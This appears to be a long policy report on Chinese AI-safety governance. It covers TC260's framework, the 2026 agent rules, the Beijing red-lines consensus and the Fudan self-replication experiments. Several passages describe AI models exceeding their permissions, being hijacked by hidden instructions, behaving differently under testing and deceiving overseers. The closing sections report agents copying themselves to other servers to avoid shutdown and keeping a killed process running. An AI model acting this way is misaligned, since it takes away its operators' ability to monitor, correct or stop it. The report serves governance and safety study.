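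In 2.0 this principle was about risks to human survival and development. 3.0 puts those words under the first principle, which calls for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. The principle on loss of control now has a more immediate subject.

The introduction to the principles goes further in one respect, calling on people to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). This asks only for study, and a company can't comply with a norm that nobody has written. "Consensus" presumably means agreement between countries, since the fourth principle calls for international cooperation through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization. The same paragraph also makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so a developer deciding whether to release a model or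 wait for more tests would find support for either choice.

The overview of risks still says that AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics could even extend to AI breaking away from human control (脱离人类控制), which it classes as a derivative risk. The overview alone does not show whether TC260 has kept the 2025 list of four steps in the detailed entry, part 2.3.

According to the Chinese version's table of contents, all the derivative risks together take up about two pages and their countermeasures about one, while a new appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine. Length is a crude measure of emphasis, but the practical work in the rest of the document also focuses on agents.

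### The May 2026 policy on agents

Much of that practical effort began with the 8 May 2026 joint policy on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the three agencies behind the policy set out 19 typical uses for agents. The policy is meant to increase the use of agents as well as restrain them. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites a target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

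The Straits Times reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The term covers two risks that the CAC official lists separately, unauthorized actions (越权操作) and behavioral loss of control (行为失控). An agent that opens a confidential salary file without permission would be taking an unauthorized action, while one that keeps sending reminders after its user has told it to stop would be showing behavioral loss of control.

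Against this the policy sets four abilities, which are to detect improper behavior, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. Suppose that an office agent has the job of tidying a shared folder and starts deleting signed contracts:

- To detect the problem, software has to notice that the deletions don't fit the task.
- To intervene, a person or another program pauses the agent or corrects its instructions.
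- To block it, the operator cuts off its access to the folder.
- To recover, the operator restores the contracts from a backup.

The Chinese wording is softer than that of news reports, which describe these four abilities as requirements on developers, at least where it lists them together. In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, they appear in a paragraph about improving the tools for building agents. The agencies call for developing security tools and improving the four abilities, but don't specify who must have them or the penalty for a company that doesn't. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), a guide for companies, likewise calls the document a policy, while treating it as a sign of where regulation is going.

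The rules on who decides are clearer. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of an analysis by the Chinese magazine Caixin, lists three tiers of decision: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. Applying for a loan might belong in the first tier, buying something below an agreed price in the second, and sorting email in the third. Users have a right to know what the agent decides, and they keep the final decision. This probably means that they can overrule the agent and that it must not exceed what they have authorized, since requiring them to approve every step would make the third tier pointless.

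Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whom China Policy cites, reads the document as guidance for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies that want to test and introduce agents. This audience affects the document's force, because a state-owned enterprise will probably follow a policy from three powerful agencies even without a penalty clause, while a small developer may not.

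### From policy to device checks and a mandatory standard

More detailed documents followed. On 1 July TC260 issued a practice guideline on assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology trade group. The September appendix to Framework 3.0 covers a similar life cycle. OhmyNews reports that it asks operators to:

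- give each agent its own identity
- grant it only the permissions it needs
- have a person approve high-risk operations
- withdraw its credentials and clear up leftover processes when they retire it.

OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure. The comparison highlights the appendix's assumption that the operator knows which agents it has. Clearing up leftover processes is the measure most relevant to self-replication, since a forgotten process with valid credentials could keep running after everyone thought the agent was gone.

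In November the industry ministry turned part of this into checks on devices. Under a notice in IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), phones, tablets and wearables with built-in agents must pass a test of how agent and device work together before getting a network access permit. Agents on such devices should carry a unique identity code. A manufacturer that upgrades an agent already in use must file a plan beforehand and a report afterwards, and experts assess the upgrade before full release. An agent may not force access to another app without the developer's consent.

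This is firmer than anything in the May policy, because a manufacturer without a permit faces commercial consequences. The check on upgrades is especially sensible, as a new model in the same phone may behave quite differently from the old one. But the notice mainly covers permissions, data security, fraud and communications. It has no test for deception or copying, and it applies to consumer devices, whereas the July intrusion began in a developer's test environment.

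Twenty organizations, including CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued a convention on agents on 4 November. According to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* (2026), CAICT presented it as carrying out the May policy's call for self-regulation. The signatories promise to develop ways to build rules into agents and test whether the agents comply. They also promise to accept supervision from industry bodies and the public, but this is a weak check on the quality of the tests.

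The mandatory national standard on agent safety would carry more weight than all of these. The Standard reported in mid-September 2026 that drafting had begun. That is the latest firm information, so it is unclear whether a draft for public comment had followed by early December. The agent standard is distinct, at least on paper, from the mandatory standards that the May policy supports, which cover only health care, transport, media and public security. Until a text appears, it is impossible to tell whether the general standard will cover agents that developers are still testing or only those on sale.

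### Where misuse ends and loss of control begins

The boundary between misuse and loss of control matters because the two need different remedies. Cyberattacks are a good test of that boundary because the harm can be the same whether or not a person ordered the attack.

| Case | Who intends the harm | Entry in Framework 3.0 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs an agent to attack a company | The criminal | Spread of cyberattack capabilities, 2.2.3(a) | Application |
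| An agent with a lawful task attacks on its own | No person | Autonomous cyberattacks, 2.2.3(c), and behavior deviating from expectation, 2.1.1(d) | Application and inherent |
| An attacker hijacks someone else's agent | The attacker | Hijacking of goals, credentials or tools, 2.2.1, and injection attacks, 2.1.1(c) | Application and inherent |

The criminal's case is misuse because someone does control the agent, though it is the wrong person. TC260 is concerned that AI lowers the skill an attack requires, since a person can now give the orders in everyday language. It adds that attackers could build autonomous cyber weapons and spread them. If the criminal later wanted to stop such a weapon and couldn't, the case would also become one of loss of control.

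TC260's clearest case of loss of control is an agent that has a legitimate goal but oversteps the rules, "spontaneously" (自发) forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack itself. In severe cases, this could cause a widespread incident without warning. A second box explains that this can happen because agents can use networks, run programs and handle files, so faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when constraints, isolation and monitoring are weak.

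TC260 nevertheless puts this case under the same heading as the criminal's, because it groups both by their effect on cybersecurity. It introduces application risks as cases of mistaken use, abuse and malicious use. An attack that no person intended fits that description only if the mistake was giving the agent too much access, which will sometimes be true. The entry on behavior deviating from expectation better describes the cause of such an attack.

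Hijacking lies in between. The Mondaq guide gives the example of hidden instructions in a web page or email that lead a company's agent to send customer data to an outsider. The company has lost control of its agent, but a person is still directing it, so this is best described as misuse through somebody else's system. In the military analogy from Tsinghua CISS, the company keeps overall control and the attacker gains effective control of the particular act.

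An investigator may not be able to tell a hijacked agent from one that failed on its own. TC260's entry on agents' reasoning and planning lists design limits, changes in the environment and malicious interference as causes of the same failures. Strict permissions help in both cases, because an agent without access to customer data can't send it anywhere. They don't stop a criminal who runs an agent on their own computer and sets its permissions. In that case, the developer has to make the model refuse harmful requests, and defenders have to protect the target.

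Robots make the categories even harder to separate. TC260 gives physical machines their own heading in 3.0 and warns that one machine out of control could set off a chain of accidents in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles. Wen Yuheng, the jurist who discussed 3.0 with CCTV News, sees a structural change behind the separate headings for agents and robots. He said older digital systems mostly brought the physical world into cyberspace, whereas what agents do in cyberspace now affects the physical world.

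### Whether rules for overstepping agents would restrain an AI that seeks power

There is a good case that the agent rules would help. An AI seeking resources it had not been given would have to exceed its permissions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Giving each agent its own identity makes an unexpected agent easier to notice. Requiring human approval for high-risk operations lets a person block the system from getting many of the things it would need. These measures work the same way whether the agent is pursuing power or just trying to finish an assigned task, so regulators don't have to decide which it is doing.

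An AI may also gain power without overstepping its limits. If a government office lets an agent draft its decisions, and officials approve the drafts because they are usually good, the agent's influence grows with everyone's consent. The Mondaq guide describes a related risk, in which an agent wins a person's trust with fluent or authoritative explanations and the person then carries out the harmful act. The record would show a properly authorized human decision. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker protection than it sounds, and it will become weaker as people delegate more, which the adoption target encourages.

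The rules also rely on observing what an agent does. TC260's box describes models that disguise their actions and perform differently in tests. A monitor that catches a clumsy agent deleting contracts might miss a more capable one that has learned which behavior triggers an alert. An operator can't recover from damage until somebody notices it, and even then can restore deleted files but not make leaked information secret again.

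The largest gap may be in when the rules apply. Under the May policy, developers should keep agents safe from research through deployment, so the policy does not formally exclude the laboratory. But its decision tiers are designed for agents that have a user, and the November checks are designed for finished devices. The July agents had neither a user nor a finished device, and an AI that is improving its successor might never become a product. Rules on user permissions would not cover such an AI or slow the self-accelerating trend that TC260 describes in its preface.

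The agent rules seriously address the early steps of the scenario, particularly unauthorized access to resources, but deal poorly with influence gained with permission and rapid progress inside a laboratory. The mandatory standard could partly fix this if it required developers to contain and monitor agents during testing, before selling them.

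## The Beijing consensus on red lines

Six months before TC260 issued Framework 1.0, Chinese and Western scientists asked for a ban on several behaviors that the framework later listed as risks. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and signed a short statement setting out five red lines for AI systems. Its English title is *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024). The Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识 ("Beijing AI Safety International Consensus"), does not mention red lines.

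### Who met and who signed

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research group FAR.AI, co-hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin had convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Participants at Ditchley asked governments to prevent the worst outcomes from "malicious or careless actors", in a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

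The Oxford statement also recommended defining red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of a system and all its copies, a passage quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. The Beijing statement added the list of red lines that the Oxford statement lacked, but dropped the explicit demand for a shutdown.

Twenty-four people signed the consensus in Beijing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Thirteen held posts in China, and the Western signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Most of the posts below come from the organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and a few of the people listed have since changed jobs.

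| Chinese signatory | Post |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Turing Award winner; dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences |
| Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Director of an AI ethics and governance centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
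| Yang Yaodong (杨耀东) | Assistant professor at Peking University; head of an alignment laboratory |
| Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) | Founding chairman of BAAI |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Chairman of BAAI |
| Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) | Director of BAAI |
| Fu Ying (傅莹) | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zhang Peng (张鹏) | Founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI |
| Li Hang (李航) | Head of research at ByteDance |
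| Tian Tian (田天) | Chief executive of RealAI |
| Tian Suning (田溯宁) | Founder and chairman of China Broadband Capital |

The surprising signatories are Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, who, as Concordia AI points out, had not previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI. But their signatures did not commit either company to any particular safety measure. No serving Chinese minister or regulator signed.

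On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. The organizers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic about the statement but omits their names, their agencies and whether they promised anything. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* treats their attendance as a hint of tacit approval. That is plausible, since foreign scientists could hardly have briefed senior officials in Beijing against the government's wishes. However, the officials may have welcomed the discussion without accepting its conclusions.

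The statement binds no government. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, places the Beijing meeting among "Track 2" initiatives, meaning unofficial talks, and credits such talks with informing later official negotiations. Any influence on TC260 is harder to show. Framework 1.0 includes self-replication and power-seeking, as the scientists' list does, but TC260 had warned AI providers about self-replication shortly before the meeting. Both groups may simply have been reading the same research.

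### What the five lines forbid

The signatories blame catastrophic risk on both misuse and loss of control, but do not assign each red line to one or the other. The last column below is therefore an interpretation.

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Loss of control |
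| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Loss of control |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Either |
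| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it can or will cross the other lines | Loss of control |

The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are stricter than the one on power. On the first three, the signatories object to a system having the ability at all, while on power they object only to its taking action. A model that could copy itself would therefore cross a red line even if it had never done so.

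What a system is "able" to do also depends on where it runs, so a developer could follow the rule on copying either by building a less capable model or by containing a capable one. The statement doesn't specify which is preferable.

The scope of the rule on power depends on the word "unduly". Suppose a company gives an agent its social media accounts to run, and the agent attracts a million followers. It has gained influence by doing its job. If it then used the accounts to promote a manager who was likely to give it wider permissions, most people would call that undue. Many cases lie between these two, and the statement doesn't specify who should judge them.

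The red line on weapons is most clearly about misuse, because it covers what "actors" can do with a system's help. The word "substantially" implies a comparison with what those people could have done with textbooks and a search engine. The red line on cyberattacks is harder to classify, because a system could carry out an autonomous attack on a criminal's orders or without any orders. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some ability to carry out autonomous attacks. Whether they crossed the red line depends on how much damage counts as equivalent to a serious financial loss.

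The rule on deception covers only a system that can consistently fool its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four red lines, not a chatbot that flatters users or invents a reference. It therefore protects the tests for those lines. This matters for misuse too, because examiners can't enforce the rule on weapons if a model can hide its knowledge of nerve agents from them.

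None of the five red lines covers political content, public opinion or employment, even though more than half of the signatories worked in China. Self-awareness is also missing, although TC260 would include it in September. The scientists kept to behaviour that an outsider could in principle observe, which matters more for a ban than for a list of risks.

### Registration, audits and a third of the budget

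Most of the enforcement proposals are addressed to governments. The signatories wanted each country to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size gives a rough early indication of how capable the model may be. Through registration, a government would learn which powerful systems exist inside its borders and gain a way to restrict their distribution and operation.

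The idea had supporters in China outside the meeting. According to Concordia AI, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law on 16 March that would require "critical AI systems" to be registered and tested annually. It would cover foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers build products on) above a "certain" scale. Neither the draft law nor the Beijing statement gives a figure, and neither does the later Framework 1.0.

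The signatories would enforce the red lines between countries through access to global markets. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and countries that failed an international audit would lose that access. If a country let its companies skip tests for self-replication, they could still build untested models but would struggle to sell them abroad. This would put pressure on exporters, but much less on military laboratories or companies content with a home market of more than a billion people. It would also work only if the United States and China accepted the same auditors.

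The statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that a system will not cross the lines. The signatories mention rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as evidence. For example, a tester might give a model a thousand opportunities to copy itself and count the successes. A guarantee would put an upper limit on the probability of success, and a proof would rule it out. For today's large models, developers can realistically offer only tests.

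Finally, the signatories ask AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Later that month Zhang Hongjiang, one of the signatories, publicly asked for at least 10 or 15 percent. The one-third figure therefore looks more like a starting point for negotiation than a planned level of spending.

### Three cases that strain "approval and assistance"

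The rule on copying and self-improvement exempts systems that act with explicit human approval and assistance. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the Beijing wording with two alternatives. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul were concerned about replication without "explicit human approval or permission", which suggests that consent alone would be enough. Russell would forbid any attempt at self-replication, because a system that can copy itself to other machines can escape termination. The Beijing rule falls between these two and is the only one that requires human assistance.

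#### An agent copies itself on a general order

A user tells an agent to finish a large data analysis by morning and to use whatever it needs. The agent rents servers and starts twenty copies of itself to share the work.

The user approved the goal and, loosely, the means, but did not explicitly approve copying, and nobody assisted. On a literal reading, the agent has therefore crossed the line. Yet the same result would be unremarkable if the operator had built a function that started up to twenty helpers, only on the company's own machines, and stopped them at eight o'clock, because a person would then have approved the copying in advance and supplied the means for it.

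The difference is mostly whether anyone can find and stop the copies. A sensible standard would count advance approval as explicit only if it specified how many copies could be made, where they would run and for how long, so clicking "allow all" would not qualify.

#### A laboratory's AI writes most of its successor

The signatories count the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as replication or improvement. The rule therefore applies to a laboratory whose model writes most of the code for the next model. But the laboratory probably does not cross the red line, because managers have approved the project and engineers presumably still choose the aims, buy the chips and start the training run.

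There may be no obvious moment when the red line is crossed. If the model's code becomes too long or too strange for the engineers to follow, they may keep approving it because the last version worked. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. At the least, approval should come before each major training run, from someone with the authority to refuse and enough time and information to do so.

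Requiring "assistance" as well as approval means that people can stop the process by doing nothing, as long as it cannot continue without their work. A fully automated laboratory where a manager presses a button once a month has approval but hardly any assistance, so the Beijing wording would forbid it, while the Seoul wording might allow it. The statement does not specify how much of the work people must do. The percentage of code they write would be a poor measure, since the few lines they still write may be the important ones.

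#### A person releases a self-copying program

The red line on self-replication bars AI systems from copying themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Someone who builds an AI program that copies itself from computer to computer and deliberately releases it has explicitly approved the copying and assisted with it. If that approval covers every later copy, the rule permits the self-replication it should prevent.

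The rule makes sense only if each new generation of copies needs its own approval. An approved first copy would then be allowed, but a second copy that the program made by itself would cross the red line. The signatories ask only for approval by a "human", which could include a criminal. The approval should come from a person who answers for the system and has permission to use the machines where the copies run.

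The release is misuse, and it becomes loss of control if the person who released the program can no longer stop it. If the program broke into other people's computers and did enough damage, the rule on cyberattacks would also apply. A program that spread only to machines with open access might not fall under that rule, so the rule on copying has to cover this case.

### Objections and the statements that followed

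Critics' first complaint about red lines is that the thresholds are vague. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw difficulties. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For instance, a ban on models starting training runs on more than a thousand chips would be easy to check, but a laboratory could obey it and still automate everything else. Another interviewee feared that lines drawn too early would hold back beneficial work. A former researcher at a leading laboratory was more positive and called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

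The signatories had conceded part of this in Beijing, where they called for methods to put the red lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They returned to the problem at a meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, which *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes as focused on enforcing the Beijing lines. The meeting ended the day before TC260 issued Framework 1.0, though nothing suggests that the two events were connected.

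IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

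For self-replication, an early warning might come when a model can find its own files and rent a server but still fails to get the copy running. Scrutiny would then rise before a model reached the red line, which answers the complaint that the limits are sudden and arbitrary. But the Venice statement gives no numbers for the limits themselves. The online magazine Futurism also found the statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about. That criticism is a little unfair, since the signatories refer readers to the Beijing red lines. The July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further, with both early-warning indicators and red lines for self-replication and other dangers.

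Verification is a harder problem. The Beijing statement relies on an international audit without explaining how the auditors would learn what a secretive company or a rival state was doing. The scientists asked in Venice for research on ways for one state to check another's claims without obtaining its secrets. They suggested independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. For example, a chip that kept a reliable record of its use could help confirm that a country had declared all its large training runs.

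These were research proposals, and the signatories wanted new global funds to pay for them. They also admitted that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Examiners may be able to tell from a chip's records that a large training run took place, but not whether the resulting model will deceive them. Verification is therefore more promising for rules about computing power than for rules about how a system tends to behave.

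The next meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was mainly about deception. Its statement calls for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes a change of tone from earlier statements, which had treated the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai statement says that some systems already have the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Its signatories included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, the industry ministry's research body. He was closer to the Chinese state than any Beijing signatory still in post, but he signed only as a scientist.

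In October 2026, fifteen months after Shanghai, scientists were still asking for an international body. About 400 of them, from 34 countries, wanted it to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They considered companies' voluntary commitments insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, such failures are a reason to set containment standards.

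AI development may also have already passed the red lines. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that existing models could already copy themselves. On self-improvement, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research, which suggests that a red line against unapproved self-improvement was not yet effective.

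A red line needs a consequence for crossing it, and the Beijing statement is weaker than the Oxford one on this point. If a test showed that a model could copy itself without approval, the Oxford signatories would presumably have wanted the model shut down, while the Beijing statement would leave the response to a registration system and market sanctions that don't yet exist.

One response has been to revise the red line. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026) holds that no organization should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them. This is weaker than the Beijing rule, because a laboratory could automate nearly everything and still comply if it could monitor and halt the systems. But it is easier to apply, since an inspector can ask to see those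 controls and test them.

The Beijing group's attention has moved towards misuse. At its fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Bengio, Russell and others warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), covers cyberattacks first, then biological weapons. It lists loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems near the end, among broader future risks.

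This is mostly a judgement about urgency. The signatories present the cyber threat as a warning of what will happen with loss of control if governments again prepare too late. They also propose a firmer remedy than the one in Beijing. They want a "legal compact", rather than voluntary promises, to set thresholds for cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release. If governments agreed to that for cyberattacks, they would have a model for the other red lines.

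### Other Chinese uses of "red line"

"Red line" (红线) is an everyday term in Chinese administration. The best-known example is the farmland red line, which requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of arable land. Officials can measure the area and know when it falls below the limit. A Chinese speaker who calls for red lines on AI may mean an ordinary regulatory limit of this kind and not be thinking about AI escaping control.

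Premier Li Qiang said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met, that AI development should have a red line that must not be crossed. This was a general call for limits, without a list like the scientists' five red lines. His later remarks were also broad. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that works on extreme AI risk, quotes his call at a July 2025 conference for a global governance framework with "broad consensus". He also argued there that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI. That remark shares an aim with the Beijing statement but includes none of its prohibitions.

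Advisers who spoke of red lines at the March 2026 Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, were concerned with jobs and data. Limits on replacing workers or collecting personal information restrict companies whose AI is doing what they want. These limits address social stability rather than whether people can stop an AI system. A news report that a Chinese adviser wants red lines for AI is therefore weak evidence of concern about loss of control unless it specifies what the lines would forbid.

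Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing statement, argues that humans as well as machines need red lines. He wants both to practise the "unity of knowing and acting", an idea from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that people who don't act on a truth don't really know it. By this standard, a laboratory that knows its model can copy itself but still gives it an open network connection would have crossed a human red line, whatever the model does next.

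In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng considers risk prevention a passive approach and looks beyond it to a working symbiosis between people and machines. He also raises the possibility that a self-evolving AI will learn to use human limitations to reach its goals. Banning certain AI behavior does not address those limitations. For example, a deceptive system could exploit an engineer's habit of approving code without reading it.

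Symbiosis is too vague to enforce, but rules for people can be enforced, because a court can fine a company or imprison a person and can do neither to a program. A law forbidding anyone to release a self-copying program would also close the gap in that case. The Rome Declaration already takes this approach by placing duties on organizations and governments. Such duties don't replace limits on the systems themselves, because a model may copy itself even when everyone in the laboratory has followed the rules.

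## Self-replication experiments and tests for loss of control

Researchers have probably tested self-replication more directly than any other part of TC260's scenario. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made one of the boldest claims about it, that two freely available AI models had already crossed the self-replication red line. Seven months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested newer models and found that none had crossed any red line. The two groups meant different things by "red line", so their findings conflict less than they appear to.

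### Four meanings of self-replication

People use the word for at least four achievements, which differ greatly in difficulty:

- **Copying files.** A model is a set of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Any computer user can copy such files to another disk, and a copy that nobody starts does nothing.
- **Starting a working copy.** The copy needs suitable hardware and software, and something has to launch it. After that there are two systems that can act.
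- **Spreading to machines one does not control.** The system has to break into somebody else's computer, or get access by paying or deceiving its owner.
- **Surviving attempts at removal.** The copies keep running, or come back, after people notice them and try to delete them.

Suppose a company asks its AI agent to back itself up. If the agent saves its files to a spare disk, it has copied itself. If it launches a second agent on a spare company server, it has started a working copy. If it gets into another firm's server and launches itself there, it has spread. If it is still running there after that firm's engineers have wiped their machines, it has survived removal.

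Spreading and survival are much more dangerous than the other two, because an operator can switch off a copy on their own server as easily as the original. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, divides the problem similarly. Its 201 tasks cover acquiring resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting. Getting the weights out is much harder than ordinary copying if the developer guards them. This obstacle disappears with an open-weight model, because anyone, including an agent running on the model, can download the weights.

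### The two Fudan studies

Pan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Neither was among the strongest models of the time, and on a coding benchmark they ranked on average more than ten places behind OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0. The researchers chose these models because both could run locally. An agent built on o1 depends on OpenAI's servers, so its "copy" would stop working if OpenAI switched those servers off.

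A language model by itself only produces text, so the team put each model inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. They told the resulting agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if the agent created a separate system that had the same functions as the original and kept running afterwards. This required two running programs, one for the copied model and one for the copied agent.

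Each model had ten trials. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine and the Llama agent in five, hence the 90 and 50 percent success rates that news reports usually quote. With so few trials, a standard statistical estimate puts Llama's true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, and Qwen's from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. But the main claim was that self-replication is possible, and one clean success would be enough to show it, so the small sample matters less than how the experiment was set up.

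Neither model refused the order to replicate, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to do so. In three trials the Llama agent failed to find a way to replicate. It sometimes started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's underlying model. In one failed trial an agent identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model, which ended its run. This looks more like a troubleshooting mistake than a drive to survive.

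The trials the team counted ran on one isolated machine, so the copy was on the same machine as the original. In preliminary runs, an agent had copied itself across a local network to a second machine, also owned by the researchers. The team then built two scenarios that were more threatening, and some trials succeeded in both. In one, the agent was told to replicate and to give its copy the same instruction. In the other, the researchers added code, as a malicious user might, that made the agent replicate whenever someone tried to shut it down.

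*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the follow-up of March 2025, extended the test to 32 models from nine families and reported that 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. Other passages in the paper mention nine successful models, 30 models tested and eight families, figures probably left over from a draft written before the team added two DeepSeek models.

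The task was harder this time. The agent had to use login details from its instructions to obtain a separate virtual computer on the same physical server, move itself there, install software that the researchers had deliberately left out, and start the copy. A tester then greeted the copy to see whether it replied. The larger models had two hours and the smaller ones had 40 minutes. These limits represented the time before a human supervisor would notice an escape.

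The success rate reached 70 percent for two of the models. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30 percent of its trials. Models with higher average scores on LiveBench, a broad public test of general ability, tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.69). Models have improved much since then, so if the relationship has held, a task this well prepared is probably no longer difficult for the best of them.

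### Whether the agents crossed a red line

Under the Beijing consensus, no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers approved the replication by telling the agents to do it. They also helped considerably by providing the scaffold, a machine with enough computing power, and a project folder containing the model's weights and startup scripts. An ordinary installation script can reliably copy a program to a prepared server without this counting as a loss of control. Unlike such a script, the agents worked out the steps from a one-sentence order and found ways around obstacles.

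The Fudan team answers these objections in the follow-up. To the objection about the supplied machine, they reply that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities, and that they were testing only replication. They add that people already give agents access to other devices, for instance to help manage servers, and that an agent may come across login details while reading files. This is a good reply, because an agent that looks after a company's servers already has most of what the team provided.

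They say that they triggered replication by hand to keep control of the experiment, and that other developers' tests work the same way. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do), and cite other studies for evidence of propensity. A malicious person could also order a system to replicate, but the danger would then begin as misuse.

The researchers also tried to show that an agent would replicate without being told to. The agent received a notice that it would be permanently shut down and replaced by a new version. Its instruction was to analyze the notice and try to maintain "the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. It put a complete copy of the old version on another server. The instruction was close to an order to replicate, however, and the notice mentioned self-replication as the reason for the upgrade. A conscientious human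 administrator might also have made a backup. In a separate shutdown test, which the researchers ran once, they explicitly told the agent to keep its process from being killed, and it set up a background service that restarted the process.

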